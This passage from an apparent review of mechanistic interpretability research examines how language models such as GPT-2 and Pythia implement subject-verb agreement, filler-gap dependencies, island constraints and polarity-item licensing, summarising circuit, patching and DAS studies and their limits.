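- "The athlete that the managers" (followed by "like")
- "The athlete that the managers like" (followed by "does")

The last two are hard to handle together, because the first verb has to agree with "managers" and the second with "athlete". But Arora and colleagues selected the neurons for each type separately and then averaged the scores, so their result does not show that one circuit can find the right noun for both verbs. They also ablated only MLP neurons and left the attention heads intact, so about 200 neurons are enough when the heads move information as usual.

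In *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, Africa (2025) searched for the heads instead. The simplest task was to continue a name such as "Alice" with "walks" rather than "walk". Africa ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small by their effect on the verb and added them to the circuit one by one, keeping those that improved accuracy. All other heads received activations from randomly chosen prompts. With 12 of the model's 144 heads, the circuit reached an accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.70 for the whole model.

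Other prompts gave worse results. For plural subjects such as "Alice and Bob", a circuit of 23 heads reached only 0.53, barely above chance, compared with 0.88 for the whole model. When the prompts combined plurals, negation, irregular verbs and other complications, the search needed 125 heads, most of the model, to reach 0.80. Africa warns against drawing conclusions from the weak circuits, because a search that adds one head at a time can miss heads that only help in combination. Even the successful circuit provides little evidence about structure, since "Alice" is the only noun in its prompts.

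### How the circuit changes during training

Yao and colleagues (2026) tracked neurons and heads together through training in Pythia-1B and ten versions of the smaller Pythia-410M, each started from a different random seed. Each model trained for 143,000 steps. They counted a pair such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" as correct only if the model assigned a higher probability to the right verb in both cases.

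At step 512, every model chose singular verbs regardless of the subject, so all got less than 2% of pairs right. By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, Pythia-1B got 99.0% right and the smaller models got a median of 96.9%. After that, the average strength of the preference for the correct verb stayed nearly constant, but the components that produced it kept changing.

To measure the size of the circuit, Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons at the subject's position by their RelP scores. They then estimated how many of the top neurons it took to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency:

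| Training step | Neurons at the subject, Pythia-1B | Leading head, Pythia-1B | Score of that head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | L15 H7 | 49% |
| 5,000 | 83 | L15 H7 | 51% |
| 8,000 | 42 | L15 H7 | 43% |
| 18,000 | 21 | L13 H7 | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | L13 H7 | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | L13 H7 | 67% |

L13 H7 means head 7 in layer 13, counting from zero. A head's score is the lower of its necessity and its sufficiency. The number of neurons fell steeply at first, then levelled off with some fluctuation. Most neurons in the later sets were also in the earlier, larger ones. Eight of the ten smaller models followed the same pattern, starting with 345 to 766 neurons at step 2,000 and ending with 6 to 58.

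The other two had sudden spikes in training loss, after which the number of neurons jumped up again. In one of them, none of the 12 neurons in the set at step 50,000 was among the 30 in the final set, yet the model's agreement behaviour had not worsened.

The heads changed as well. In Pythia-1B, two heads in the last layer, L15 H7 and L15 H2, contributed most at first, but L13 H7 had overtaken them by step 18,000. Many of the same neurons stayed important during the change but switched from one route to the other. The leading head also changed between step 2,000 and the end of training in six of the ten smaller models, sometimes to an earlier layer and sometimes to a later one. Yao and colleagues don't know why the circuits shrink or move.

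The rule may have stayed the same through these changes. Tigges and colleagues (2024), cited by Yao and colleagues, found that the algorithm for several tasks stayed the same while the components carrying it out were replaced. A list of neurons and heads therefore describes one model at one moment, and a statement of the rule would have to describe what successive circuits have in common.

### From "key" to "is" in Pythia-1B

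Yao and colleagues then looked for a very small circuit in the final version of Pythia-1B. They started from 21 neurons. Most had high RelP scores, and a few were picked by hand because their output pointed along a direction that DAS had linked to number. Removing the three that mattered least left 18 neurons, which they combined with head L13 H7. For "The key to the cabinet", the circuit works roughly as follows:

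1. The MLP in layer 0 processes "key" and probably builds the number feature. Yao and colleagues leave it out of the circuit, because its ablation damages the model's predictions too broadly.
2. In layers 1 to 12, ten neurons at "key" act as plural detectors. "Key" is singular, so they stay close to zero, just as they do for words that are not nouns. For plural nouns their average activations range from 1.0 to 3.6, and they reinforce the plural signal in the residual stream. The circuit has no matching singular detectors at this position, so here it represents singular by the absence of a plural signal.
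3. In layer 13, L13 H7 carries the number to "cabinet", where the model has to predict the verb. It reads mainly from "key". It also reads from "to", where the stream already contains some information about the subject's number, but this has only about half the effect.
4. In layers 14 and 15, eight neurons at "cabinet" influence the verb. Two of them are active after singular subjects and favour the singular form. A third is active after plural subjects and favours "are", "were" and "have", so it stays quiet here. The remaining five work against the correct form. One of these is active after singular subjects and four after plural ones.
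5. The model converts the final vector at "cabinet" into probabilities, and "is" comes out well ahead of "are".

Surprisingly, the circuit includes five neurons that oppose agreement. Ablating all of them increases the agreement gap by 25%, so the model would favor the correct verb form more strongly without them. Yao and colleagues kept these neurons to describe the mechanism as it is. A search like Africa's, which keeps only components that improve accuracy, would tend to miss them.

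On 192 test pairs, the average agreement gap is 3.48, which makes the correct verb about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages lowers the gap to 0.76, or about twice as probable, for a necessity of 78%. Replacing them with those from the sentence with the other subject number lowers the gap to −2.29. The wrong verb for the original sentence is then about ten times as probable as the correct one, for a sufficiency of 83%.

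L13 H7 produces 256 numbers at each position before they enter the residual stream. DAS found a single direction among them that has about the same effect as the whole head, with 71% necessity and 71% sufficiency, compared with 67% and 68% for the head. DAS can find directions that the model doesn't use, so the opposite test is important. When Yao and colleagues averaged out the other 255 dimensions and left this one alone, the gap stayed at 3.64, so the model needs only this one number from the head for agreement.

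The circuit is only part of Pythia-1B's agreement mechanism, and Yao and colleagues don't claim otherwise. It leaves out the layer-0 MLP, neurons at the preposition, and the secondary head L15 H2, which still has a score of 14%. They also describe the selection as a series of judgment calls and say that another choice might be smaller or better. Two checks make the choice look less arbitrary. All 18 neurons also rank among the top 35 under integrated gradients. And when the researchers replaced the activations of all the remaining neurons in the same layers and positions with activations from random sentences, agreement hardly changed, even if those sentences had subjects of the opposite grammatical number.

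### Tests on other sentences

Yao and colleagues selected the circuit using only sentences with a prepositional phrase, then tested it on other types of sentences. The WikiText examples are the beginnings of 80 sentences from Wikipedia articles.

| Sentence type | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | "The guard near the doctors" | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | "The guard that liked the doctor" | 86% | 89% |
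| Object relative clause | "The guard that the doctor liked" | 76% | 80% |
| No distractor | "The guard" | 67% | 78% |
| WikiText | "The door of the central shrine" | 73% | 82% |

The circuit also handled 13 new subject nouns (82% sufficiency) and 36 new verbs (85%). These are good results for a circuit derived from a single template, and they are evidence against the idea that the model has a separate mechanism for each pair of words.

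The result for sentences without a distractor bears on Finlayson and colleagues' two mechanisms. The subject and verb are adjacent in "The guard is", yet the same neurons and head still account for most of the effect. The overlap is only partial, however. When the researchers inserted activations from longer sentences into short ones, sufficiency was 85% to 93%, but in the other direction it was only 53% to 59%.

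The clearest failure came from adding a single adverb. In "The guard near the doctors often", sufficiency dropped to 42%, and the model still slightly favored the original verb after the swap. The full Pythia-1B model handles these sentences well, with an agreement gap of 3.70, a little larger than without the adverb. Components outside the circuit must therefore contribute much of the agreement here. Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight neurons at the end of the circuit only operate when the verb comes directly after a noun phrase, and they propose searching for different ones that operate after adverbs. English has one agreement rule for both cases, but the model may use the same mechanism for the first part and separate neurons for the last step.

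Pythia-1B also makes mistakes on about ten of the 192 pairs with a prepositional phrase. The errors occur when the distractor differs in number from the subject, as in "The guard near the doctors are". The model made fewer mistakes at step 2,000, when the circuit was much more diffuse, which Yao and colleagues call "somewhat mysterious". The small circuit cannot explain the errors because it contains no route by which the number of "doctors" could affect the verb.

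### What selects the subject

L13 H7 works at the position of "cabinet" but carries the number of "key". Yao and colleagues do not explain what causes it to read from "key" instead of "cabinet". They say a minimal agreement circuit has to store the subject's number, transport it and produce the matching verb form, which assumes that the model has already identified the subject.

Their methods, patching between "key" and "keys" and ranking neurons by RelP, also tend to miss whatever selects the subject. A more useful pair of sentences would exchange the roles of the nouns, as in "The guard near the doctors" and "The doctors near the guard". Researchers could then swap the query and key vectors of L13 H7, which determine where it attends, between the sentences without changing the values it copies.

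It isn't clear how much of the choice between nouns is left to the head. Yao and colleagues recorded how the ten plural detectors respond to nouns that directly follow an opening "The", where a noun is usually the subject. If the detectors respond just as strongly to "doctors" in "near the doctors", the head has to distinguish the subject from the other noun; otherwise, earlier layers have already done so. Unit 1150 in the LSTM was a candidate for this role, but the Pythia circuit has no counterpart.

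The test sentences also leave several rules possible. In nearly all of them, the subject is the first noun. The exceptions begin with a phrase such as "At the office, the guard near the doctors". In these sentences, the model's verb depends strongly on "guard" and the circuit reaches 85% sufficiency, so it can't simply be using the first noun. But the rule "agree with the first noun that is not part of a phrase introduced by a preposition" gives the right answer for every sentence type that Yao and colleagues tested, including all 80 examples from WikiText.

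That rule, like the simpler first-noun rule, would fail on "keeps" in "The keys that the guard keeps are on the table". Yao and colleagues' sentences don't test this, because the verbs in their relative clauses are in the past tense, and a form like "liked" is the same for singular and plural. Language models can handle the harder case to some extent. Finlayson and colleagues found that GPT-2's choice of verb inside such a clause depends strongly on the nearer noun, although a plural noun outside the clause greatly weakened its preference for a singular verb. Checking whether L13 H7 can read from "guard" for "keeps" and from "keys" for "are" would test structure much better than another set of sentences in which the subject comes first.

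### Agreement without a single circuit

In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) start from a grammatical variable, the subject's number, and search for the weights that compute it. Their method, circuit probing, learns which neurons to keep in one attention or MLP block at a time, without changing any weights. The goal is for the outputs of the remaining neurons to form two clusters, one for singular subjects and one for plural. They then ablate the neurons they kept and test whether the model gets worse at agreement.

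Circuit probing avoids a weakness of ordinary probes, which can recover variables that are irrelevant to the model's task. Lepori and colleagues trained a small transformer to compute the remainder of a² + b after division by 113, a task that doesn't require b². A linear probe recovered b² with 100% accuracy, while circuit probing reached 55%, where chance was 50%.

Researchers used circuit probing to find an agreement circuit in the attention block of layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. Ablating it cut agreement accuracy substantially, while ablating random sets of the same size did not. They identified the circuit using sentences with one distractor, but it was also important for sentences with two, such as "the books by the architects next to the executives". After "The surgeons behind the dancer", the intact model ranked "were" and "are" above "was", but without the circuit it ranked "is" and "was"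 above "were". The model's other predictions remained sensible, so the ablation had not disrupted its predictions in general.

In GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of the model, the same search could not locate the step in which the subject's number reaches the verb. No circuit it found for this step reduced agreement much when ablated, though there were small drops at layers 7 and 18. The model extracts whether a noun is singular or plural at an earlier step, which can be located. Ablating a circuit in one of the first MLPs brought agreement nearly down to chance, as it did in GPT-2 Small. This agrees with Yao and colleagues' guess about where Pythia-1B builds the number feature.

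Lepori and colleagues suggest that several blocks in GPT-2 Medium may compute the subject's number redundantly, so that the others compensate if one is lost. They didn't test this by ablating several blocks together, and they say that circuit probing cannot rule out that a model performs a computation. A single circuit spread over several blocks could produce the same result.

The other studies make it plausible that the agreement circuit is distributed in some form. Finlayson and colleagues found that in larger GPT-2 models, the strongest individual neurons have smaller effects and the effects are spread over more layers. The ten Pythia-410M models differ widely despite having the same architecture, so size is not the only factor. At the end of training, the leading head scored 88% in one of them and 32% in another. Ablating one block at a time would reveal a clear agreement circuit in the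 first model but could easily miss the one in the second.

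## The mechanism for filler–gap dependencies

Most of the sentences in the agreement experiments had the same outline: a subject noun, a phrase after it, and a verb. Filler–gap dependencies occur in sentences that look much less alike, so they are a better test of whether a model has one mechanism where a grammar has one rule. In these examples, the filler is in italics and "__" marks the gap:

- Embedded question: "I know *what* Mary bought __ today."
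- Relative clause: "The snacks *which* Mary bought __ were stale."
- Cleft: "It is *these snacks* that Mary bought __ today."
- Pseudo-cleft: "*What* Mary bought __ was cheese."
- Topicalization: "*These snacks*, Mary bought __ today."
- Tough-movement: "*These snacks* are tough to buy __ here."

The filler can be a question word or a whole noun phrase, and it can come at the start or in the middle of the sentence. The sentences also differ in use. A question asks for information, for instance, while a cleft picks out one thing from several. But in each, "bought" or "buy" lacks its usual object, and the filler supplies it. Many theories therefore derive them all by one operation, called Internal Merge in the minimalist program. Theories without movement also tend to treat them as one family. *Perturbation* (2026), a study of representations in language models, notes that linguists still debate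 how much these sentences share.

Two restrictions apply across the family. The first is that a filler and a gap need each other. Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, illustrate this with clefts and some lookalikes:

- "It is these snacks that Mary bought __ today." (filler and gap: grammatical)
- "It is apparent that Mary bought __ today." (gap only: ungrammatical)
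- "It is these snacks that Mary bought cheese today." (filler only: ungrammatical)
- "It is apparent that Mary bought cheese today." (neither: grammatical)

The gap also cannot be inside certain constituents, which linguists call islands. A relative clause is an island, so "I know what Mary bought the bag that carried __ today" is ungrammatical. The corresponding cleft, topicalization and tough-movement sentences are ungrammatical too.

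A model could learn each construction separately, with a separate copy of both restrictions for each. It would then need enough examples of every construction, including the rare ones. If it used a single mechanism for all of them, whatever it learned from questions would also apply to clefts.

### An early result against sharing

Howitt and colleagues looked for this kind of generalisation by taking an LSTM design trained on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia and retraining it with 864 extra sentences. Half were clefts and half were similar sentences without a gap. If the network treated filler–gap dependencies as a class, the extra clefts should have helped it with other constructions.

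They measured surprisal, the negative log probability of a word given the words before it:

filler effect = surprisal with a filler − surprisal without one

A filler should make the next words less surprising when the object is missing (a negative effect) and more surprising when it is present (a positive effect).

The original network showed this pattern for embedded questions, clefts and tough-movement, but not for topicalization, and the extra clefts didn't change that. They improved the network's handling of islands in clefts but worsened it in tough-movement sentences. In a second experiment, the researchers added 864 topicalization examples instead, but the network learned only half of the dependency. A filler made a gap less surprising, as it should. But "the cheese" was also less surprising in "The snacks, Mary bought the cheese last week" than in "In fact, Mary bought the cheese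 last week", when the filler should have made it more surprising.

Howitt and colleagues concluded that the network learned each construction separately. The first experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the network already handled simple clefts before the extra training and hardly improved on them, so it had little new to transfer. Both experiments also concern what a small LSTM learns from a few hundred sentences. A larger model might use one mechanism for all the constructions by the end of training, and behavioural tests alone can't show whether it does.

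### Transfer between seven constructions

Boguraev and colleagues, who first applied DAS to this question, studied seven constructions. The table shows a pair of sentence beginnings for each, with the expected continuation in brackets. The last column shows how many examples the researchers found in a collection of 16,622 English sentences from the web.

| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler | Count |
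|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question, "know" | I know who the man liked (.) | I know that the man liked (him) | 308, both types together |
| Embedded question, "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked (.) | I wonder if the man liked (him) | see above |
| Direct question | Who did the man like (?) | Did the man like (him) | 82 |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked (was) | The boy and the man liked (him) | 504 |
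| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked (.) | It was clear that the man liked (the boy) | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked (was) | That the man liked (it) | 6 |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked (.) | Actually, the man liked (the boy) | 6 |

The researchers used Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used six of the constructions to train a DAS direction at every layer and at each word from the filler to the verb, then tested each direction on the seventh. When clefts are the seventh, the intervention adds the filler signal to "It was clear that the man liked", which should otherwise continue with something like "the boy". If clefts use the same mechanism as the other six, a full stop becomes more likely, as though the sentence had begun "It was the boy that".

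Two control tasks show how much transfer to expect without a shared mechanism. One is subject–verb agreement in sentences like "The boys that the man liked are". The other is the transitivity control, in which the verb alone ("liked" or "ran") determines whether "him" or a full stop comes next.

The directions transferred to the left-out constructions. In single-clause sentences, scores on the left-out construction were significantly higher than scores on both controls at every position, and results were similar across all three model sizes. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the directions worked about as well on left-out constructions as on those in the training set at the verb, where the model must predict either an object or a gap. This would be hard to explain if the model used seven unrelated mechanisms.

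The animacy of the filler made a bigger difference. Directions trained on "who" sentences worked less well on "what" sentences, and vice versa, even within one construction. At the verb, matching animacy raised the odds score by about 4.3 points, compared with an average score of about 9. A movement rule doesn't distinguish "who" from "what". Boguraev and colleagues compare the effect to the "lexical boost" in psycholinguistics, where people repeat a sentence structure more readily if some of the words are also the same. However, their "what" sentences also have different verbs, such as "built" instead of "liked", and "it" instead of "him", so these words may explain more of the difference than animacy does.

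Transfer was also weaker when the filler and the gap were in different clauses, as in "I know who the nurse said that the man liked __". In English a filler can cross any number of clause boundaries, so a general mechanism found in single-clause sentences should work here too. The single-clause directions worked at "who", "the" and "nurse", but this is weak evidence for a general mechanism, because the model reads from left to right and at those words the sentence could still turn out to have only one clause. The effect dropped at "said", then recovered gradually and was clearly above chance at "liked", but Boguraev and colleagues still describe the transfer across clauses as "not strong".

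The experiment fits two explanations. The model may have different mechanisms for near and distant gaps, or it may have one mechanism with two parts, one that stores the filler and one that uses it up where an object is missing. In a single-clause sentence, the only verb is the one with the gap, so if there are two parts, a direction trained there would mainly capture the second. It should then work at "liked" and fail at "said", where the model still has to store the filler.

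### Three attention heads in Pythia-1B

Kumon and Yanaka patched individual heads and MLP blocks in Pythia-1B to find the components that carry the filler signal. They used the same seven constructions but drew the words from a vocabulary of 4,275, with several fillers and several possible words after the verb. This variety made them less likely to find a mechanism that works only for "who" or only for "him".

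Three heads stood out across the constructions: 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 (layer, then head). For "The man knows who the teacher liked", the mechanism works roughly as follows:

1. MLP blocks in the early layers process "who" and encode its syntactic role.
2. In layers 7 and 9, the three heads carry this information to "liked".
3. MLP blocks in later layers use it to predict a full stop instead of a word like "her".

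The agreement circuit in the same model has the same three stages, but its main head, L13 H7, is several layers further on.

Any task in which the next word depends on an earlier one might need such a route, so Kumon and Yanaka compared the results with those for sentences like "Paris is the capital of", where the model has to retrieve "France" from a similar distance. The important components had a different pattern in these sentences. The three heads appeared again in the results for 20 natural sentences with embedded questions. Patching also gave consistent results with new words and new templates, while DAS directions generalised poorly to them. Larger Pythia models and two of Google's Gemma 3 models also have a localised mechanism that the seven constructions share. Kumon and Yanaka found no comparable mechanism for polarity items.

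To test whether the heads affect the model's choice between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, they then multiplied the heads' activations by factors between 0.8 and 1.5 and measured accuracy on BLiMP. With factors above 1, accuracy on filler–gap pairs improved or stayed the same. The improvements extended to gaps in subject position, gaps after a preposition, and long-distance dependencies, although the researchers had found the heads using only object gaps. This is better evidence that the heads' role is general than another set of sentences from the original templates would be.

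Agreement also improved, but only in sentences with a distractor inside a prepositional phrase or relative clause. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads might have a more general role in tracking hierarchical structure. If so, they could help explain why L13 H7 reads from the subject instead of the nearest noun, a step missing from the agreement circuit. Layers 7 and 9 come before layer 13, so their output could influence where that head attends. Path patching from the three heads to L13 H7 could test this.

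Amplification did not noticeably improve performance on islands, centre embedding or binding (the relation between a word like "himself" and the noun it refers to). The result for islands makes sense if the heads only signal that there was a filler. Strengthening that signal makes a gap more likely everywhere, whereas respecting an island means ruling out a gap in certain places, which some other part of the model would have to do.

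### The effects of frequency and training

Boguraev and colleagues trained directions on one construction at a time and found that transfer between constructions was asymmetric, which suggests that the seven constructions do not all use exactly the same mechanism. They call a construction a source if its directions work well on others, and a sink if directions from others work well on it. Rare constructions tended to be sinks, and frequent ones had a weak tendency to be sources. The researchers suggest that training data contains enough questions for a model to develop a robust mechanism for them, which the model then reuses for rare constructions that resemble questions, such as pseudo-clefts.

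Topicalization and relative clauses didn't fit this pattern. Topicalization is rare but a poor sink, and relative clauses are the most frequent construction but a poor source. Boguraev and colleagues attribute this to differences in form. Topicalization is the only construction with a full phrase directly in the filler position, and relative clauses are the only ones embedded under a noun. Transfer was indeed stronger between constructions that share such features. But with only seven constructions and four features to choose from, it is easy to find an explanation for two exceptions.

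Frequency also affected how fast Pythia-1B learned. Kumon and Yanaka found that residual-stream patching scores for embedded questions were close to their final level by step 4,000 of 143,000, while scores for pseudo-clefts were still below their final level at step 10,000. By the end of training, both constructions relied on the shared mechanism.

Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, repeated the transfer experiment on a much smaller scale. Their model has the architecture of GPT-2 Small and learned from the BabyLM corpus, about 100 million words that approximate the language a child encounters by the age of 12. The corpus includes conversations, subtitles from children's television and simplified Wikipedia articles. They compared direct questions with topicalization, which is almost absent from speech to children, and got these odds scores after 100 million tokens:

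| Direction trained on | Tested on | Odds score |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Questions | 10.56 |
| Topicalization | Topicalization | 9.79 |
| Topicalization | Questions | 7.82 |
| Questions | Topicalization | 6.21 |

The score for questions was about 0.8 after 1 million tokens, and the effects were still weak at 10 million, with scores of around 3. By the end of training, directions transferred substantially between the two constructions, but each direction always worked better on the construction it came from. Matching animacy helped here too, by 0.67 points on average.

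Based on the earlier results, Desai and Nair had predicted that transfer would run from frequent questions to rare topicalization, but it was stronger in the opposite direction. One explanation they offer is that questions are common enough for the model to develop a representation specific to them, while topicalization has to depend on something more general. The asymmetry was small, averaging 0.57 points over training, and it may not last. According to the paper's text, the two directions of transfer were similar by the time the model had trained on a total of a billion tokens, repeating the same corpus. According to a figure caption, however, the asymmetry persisted and slightly increased.

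Desai and Nair conclude that the model needs far more input than children, who are sensitive to filler–gap dependencies by about 18 months. The comparison is indirect, because a model could handle a construction without one strong direction for it.

The continuations could also explain the transfer. A gap is followed by a question mark in one construction and a full stop in the other, so a direction that encodes "the sentence can end here" would transfer between them without representing a filler. Boguraev and colleagues' transitivity control addresses this problem for the Pythia models. Desai and Nair had no such control and acknowledge that punctuation could be a confound.

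### What the filler variable leaves out

All these transfer and patching experiments change one binary variable, which Desai and Nair call FILLER_PRESENT. It is 1 if the sentence has a filler and 0 if it doesn't. A movement rule also has to determine where the gap can be and which filler belongs to it.

The templates of Boguraev and colleagues make the first of these easy. The gap is always a direct object, and it always comes right after the last verb. A crude linear rule would be enough: "After a filler, leave out the object of the first verb that takes a noun phrase as its object." It even works for "I know who the nurse said that the man liked __", because "said" takes a clause there. The rule fails on a sentence like this one:

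"I know who the man that liked the teacher saw __."

The first such verb is "liked", but it keeps its object because it is in a relative clause inside the subject. The filler is the object of "saw". Researchers could insert the filler signal into the matching sentence with "that" instead of "who" and measure the effect at both verbs. A structural mechanism should make an object less likely after "saw" but not after "liked", while the linear rule should already make one less likely after "liked".

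Matching fillers with gaps becomes difficult when one dependency is inside another:

"I know which book the student who the teacher praised __ read __."

The first gap belongs to "who" and the second to "which book". A single on–off value can't track both. If it switches off at the first gap, the model loses "which book", and if it stays on, nothing records that one of the fillers has already been matched to its gap. The model would need a memory that retrieves the more recent filler first. None of the seven templates contains two dependencies of this kind, so the results so far don't show whether the three heads could support such a memory or only pass on a signal that some filler still needs a gap.

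The experiments also don't show whether the model represents what kind of phrase is missing. In "I know what the man built __", "what" is the object of "built". But "when" is not an object, so "I know when the man built it" keeps "it". A mechanism that reacted to any question word would wrongly predict a gap in the second sentence. Swapping activations between "what" and "when" would show whether the signal distinguishes them, which comparing "who" with "that" cannot do.

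### Islands

Islands test directly whether the model has any restriction on where gaps can be. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) lists three standard types, which these ungrammatical sentences illustrate:

- Complex noun phrase: "I know what Mary bought the bag that carried __."
- Question clause: "I know what Mary wondered who bought __."
- Adjunct clause: "I know what Mary left because John bought __."

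Children are sensitive to some of these restrictions from about age three. The same paper reports that pretrained language models also respect many of them but miss some known exceptions, such as "I know what Mary filed __ without reading __". This example is relevant to Lan, Chemla and Katzir's argument about what such models can learn. Models trained on 10 to 100 million words failed to learn that question clauses and adjuncts are islands, but the tests were stricter.

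In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) studied a fourth type, the coordination island, to find out what happens inside a model. In 1967 the linguist John Ross proposed that a filler can't come from only one part of a coordinate structure. His rule correctly excludes "I know what he hates art and loves __". But people accept "I know what she looked down and saw __", which seems to have the same structure.

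Boguraev and Mahowald used human ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, for many phrases of this kind. For each phrase they also calculated how strongly "what", compared with "that", shifts a model's prediction from an object to a gap:

score = [S(object | what) − S(object | that)] − [S(gap | what) − S(gap | that)]

S is surprisal. A high score means the model links "what" to a gap after the second verb, and a score near zero means it doesn't.

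| Phrase after "I know what she" | Human rating | GPT-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| looked down and saw __ | 6.29 | 6.75 |
| drove to the market and bought __ | 5.24 | 4.29 |
| cooked dinner and read __ | 2.76 | 0.51 |
| baked cookies and won __ | 2.16 | 0.83 |
| picked strawberries and wrote __ | 1.89 | 0.37 |

Across 25 models and 33 phrases, the correlation between the models' scores and the human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80. The scores therefore reflect the gradual differences in human judgements, which Ross's constraint alone doesn't predict.

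Boguraev and Mahowald next tested whether models process these sentences with the ordinary filler–gap mechanism. They trained DAS directions on questions without coordination, such as "I saw what she got", in GPT-2, Pythia-410M and a small Qwen2 model, then applied the directions to the coordinated phrases. The effects were strong where the model accepted the gap and weaker where it didn't. They conclude that the model uses its usual mechanism in both cases, but blocks it to different degrees.

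The strong effects in acceptable phrases are good evidence for reuse, but the weak effects in the other phrases are less informative. If "what" hardly changes the model's prediction in "what she baked cookies and won", then copying part of its representation into the sentence with "that" can hardly change the prediction either, whether the model blocks the signal or never uses it in such sentences.

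To find the blocking itself, Boguraev and Mahowald chose eight phrases that people and models clearly accept and eight that they clearly reject. They trained directions to make the prediction after a rejected phrase resemble the prediction after an accepted one. The directions also worked on phrases outside the training set, and phrases of intermediate acceptability tended to fall between the two extremes along them. The researchers compare such a direction to a drawbridge that lets the filler reach the gap or keeps it out.

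Boguraev and Mahowald expected the blocking mainly at the second verb, where it becomes clear whether the gap is acceptable, but in GPT-2 the effects were already strong at the first verb. One possible reason is that the first verb has no direct object in any of the eight accepted phrases ("looked down", "woke up") but has one in all eight rejected phrases ("baked cookies", "ate candy"). A simple classifier given only word vectors for the first verb phrase sorted all 16 phrases correctly. GPT-2 might therefore apply the rule "if the first verb has an object, don't expect a gap after the second", which doesn't involve coordinate structure. Boguraev and Mahowald say that they cannot rule out transitivity as an explanation and don't claim to have found the full blocking mechanism. Sentences like "I know what she took a deep breath and said __" would help separate the two explanations, because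 the first verb has an object and the gap still sounds acceptable.

They also measured GPT-2's activations along the direction learned at "and" in layer 6, using 100,000 short excerpts from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older books. Phrases such as "crept up and stolen" and "look up and see" were at one end, along with some uses of "to" and "for". The other end had "meat and bread" and "books and papers", along with "or" and "nor". The researchers propose that GPT-2 represents two kinds of "and", one that links the stages of an event and one that merely lists things. Their examples also fit a simpler explanation, that the direction tracks whether a noun comes right before "and". A noun usually comes there in the rejected phrases, as in "baked cookies and", and also in "meat and bread".

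If the proposal about "and" is right, it would be closer to a grammatical rule than the gradual scores suggest. Ross thought that "went to the store and bought" came from something like "went to the store to buy" and was not a real coordination. An all-or-nothing constraint could then apply only to real coordination. In unclear cases, the model's representation of "and" might fall between the two kinds, and its predictions would be intermediate too. Boguraev and Mahowald instead see the difference as a gradual property of the word's meaning. Distinguishing these accounts would require an intervention that changes the representation of "and" while keeping the verbs and their objects the same. Islands in relative clauses, question clauses and adjuncts would still need their own experiments.

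## Which mechanisms are shared across constructions and languages

A generative grammar states each rule once, so a language model that has learned the rule should reuse one mechanism wherever the rule applies. The filler–gap experiments found reuse of this kind, with three attention heads in Pythia-1B serving seven constructions. For other phenomena the evidence is mixed, and it is easy to misread, because a mechanism can be shared at several levels:

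- Units: the same individual numbers in the model's vectors matter for both constructions.
- Heads: the same attention heads carry the information.
- Directions: an intervention along one direction has the matching effect in both.
- Algorithm: the model goes through the same steps, whichever parts carry them out.

Sharing at one level doesn't guarantee sharing at another. Two heads can write to the same direction, one head can use separate directions for number and gender, and two models with no parts in common can follow the same algorithm. The algorithm is the level closest to a grammatical rule, but it is also the hardest to compare because researchers first have to work out what it is in each case.

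### The monotonicity account of polarity items

Polarity items such as "any" and "ever" can follow a varied group of words, including "not", "nobody", "rarely", "if" and "only". A model could simply memorise the list. Linguists have looked for a property that the words have in common, and a well-known proposal from the 1970s is that they create downward monotone contexts. In such a context, a statement about a set implies the same statement about any subset. Chocolate cookies are a subset of cookies, so one can compare:

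- "Mary didn't eat cookies" implies "Mary didn't eat chocolate cookies".
- "Mary ate cookies" does not imply "Mary ate chocolate cookies".

The polarity item "any" is allowed in "Mary didn't eat any cookies", where negation supports the inference from cookies to chocolate cookies. "Mary ate any cookies" is ungrammatical because the positive context is upward monotone, meaning that it supports the inference from chocolate cookies to cookies instead.

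Monotonicity is a property of a position in the sentence, not of a word. "Every senator left" implies "Every French senator left", so the noun phrase after "every" is a downward context, and "every senator who had ever left" is grammatical. The verb phrase is an upward context, because "Every senator ate chocolate cookies" implies "Every senator ate cookies", and "Every senator ate any cookies" is ungrammatical. A list of words that license "ever" and "any" would miss this difference between the noun phrase and the verb phrase.

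People's judgements support the account. The more plausible someone finds the inference from "cookies" to "chocolate cookies" in a sentence, the more acceptable they find "any" in the same place. Questions are a problem for the account, because "Did the boy ever listen?" is grammatical but many linguists deny that questions are downward monotone. Some of them have proposed that different polarity items need licensors of different strengths.

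### Evidence for monotonicity in an LSTM

In *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021) trained five LSTMs on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia. They used nine kinds of context, each with a downward and an upward version, such as "A lady rarely" and "A lady sometimes". They trained a linear probe to distinguish the two versions using the network's vector just before the polarity item.

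The probe was 97% accurate when trained on all nine kinds. It could have learned nine separate distinctions, so the researchers also trained probes on eight kinds and tested them on the ninth. Accuracy was above 90% for adverbs, "no", "not", "only" and embedded questions. It was 81% for conditionals, 80% for simple questions, 78% for quantifiers such as "every", and 66% for superlatives, where guessing would give 50%.

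This is evidence that the network marks different licensing contexts along similar directions, but not that it uses them. Three further experiments address that:

- The information that the probe relied on overlapped significantly with the information that the network used to predict polarity items.
- After retraining on text without any polarity items, the probe was still 95% accurate. It therefore doesn't just detect that "any" or "ever" is likely to come next.
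- The researchers also retrained networks after removing polarity items from one kind of context at a time. They conclude from the results that the networks use a general notion of monotonicity to predict polarity items there.

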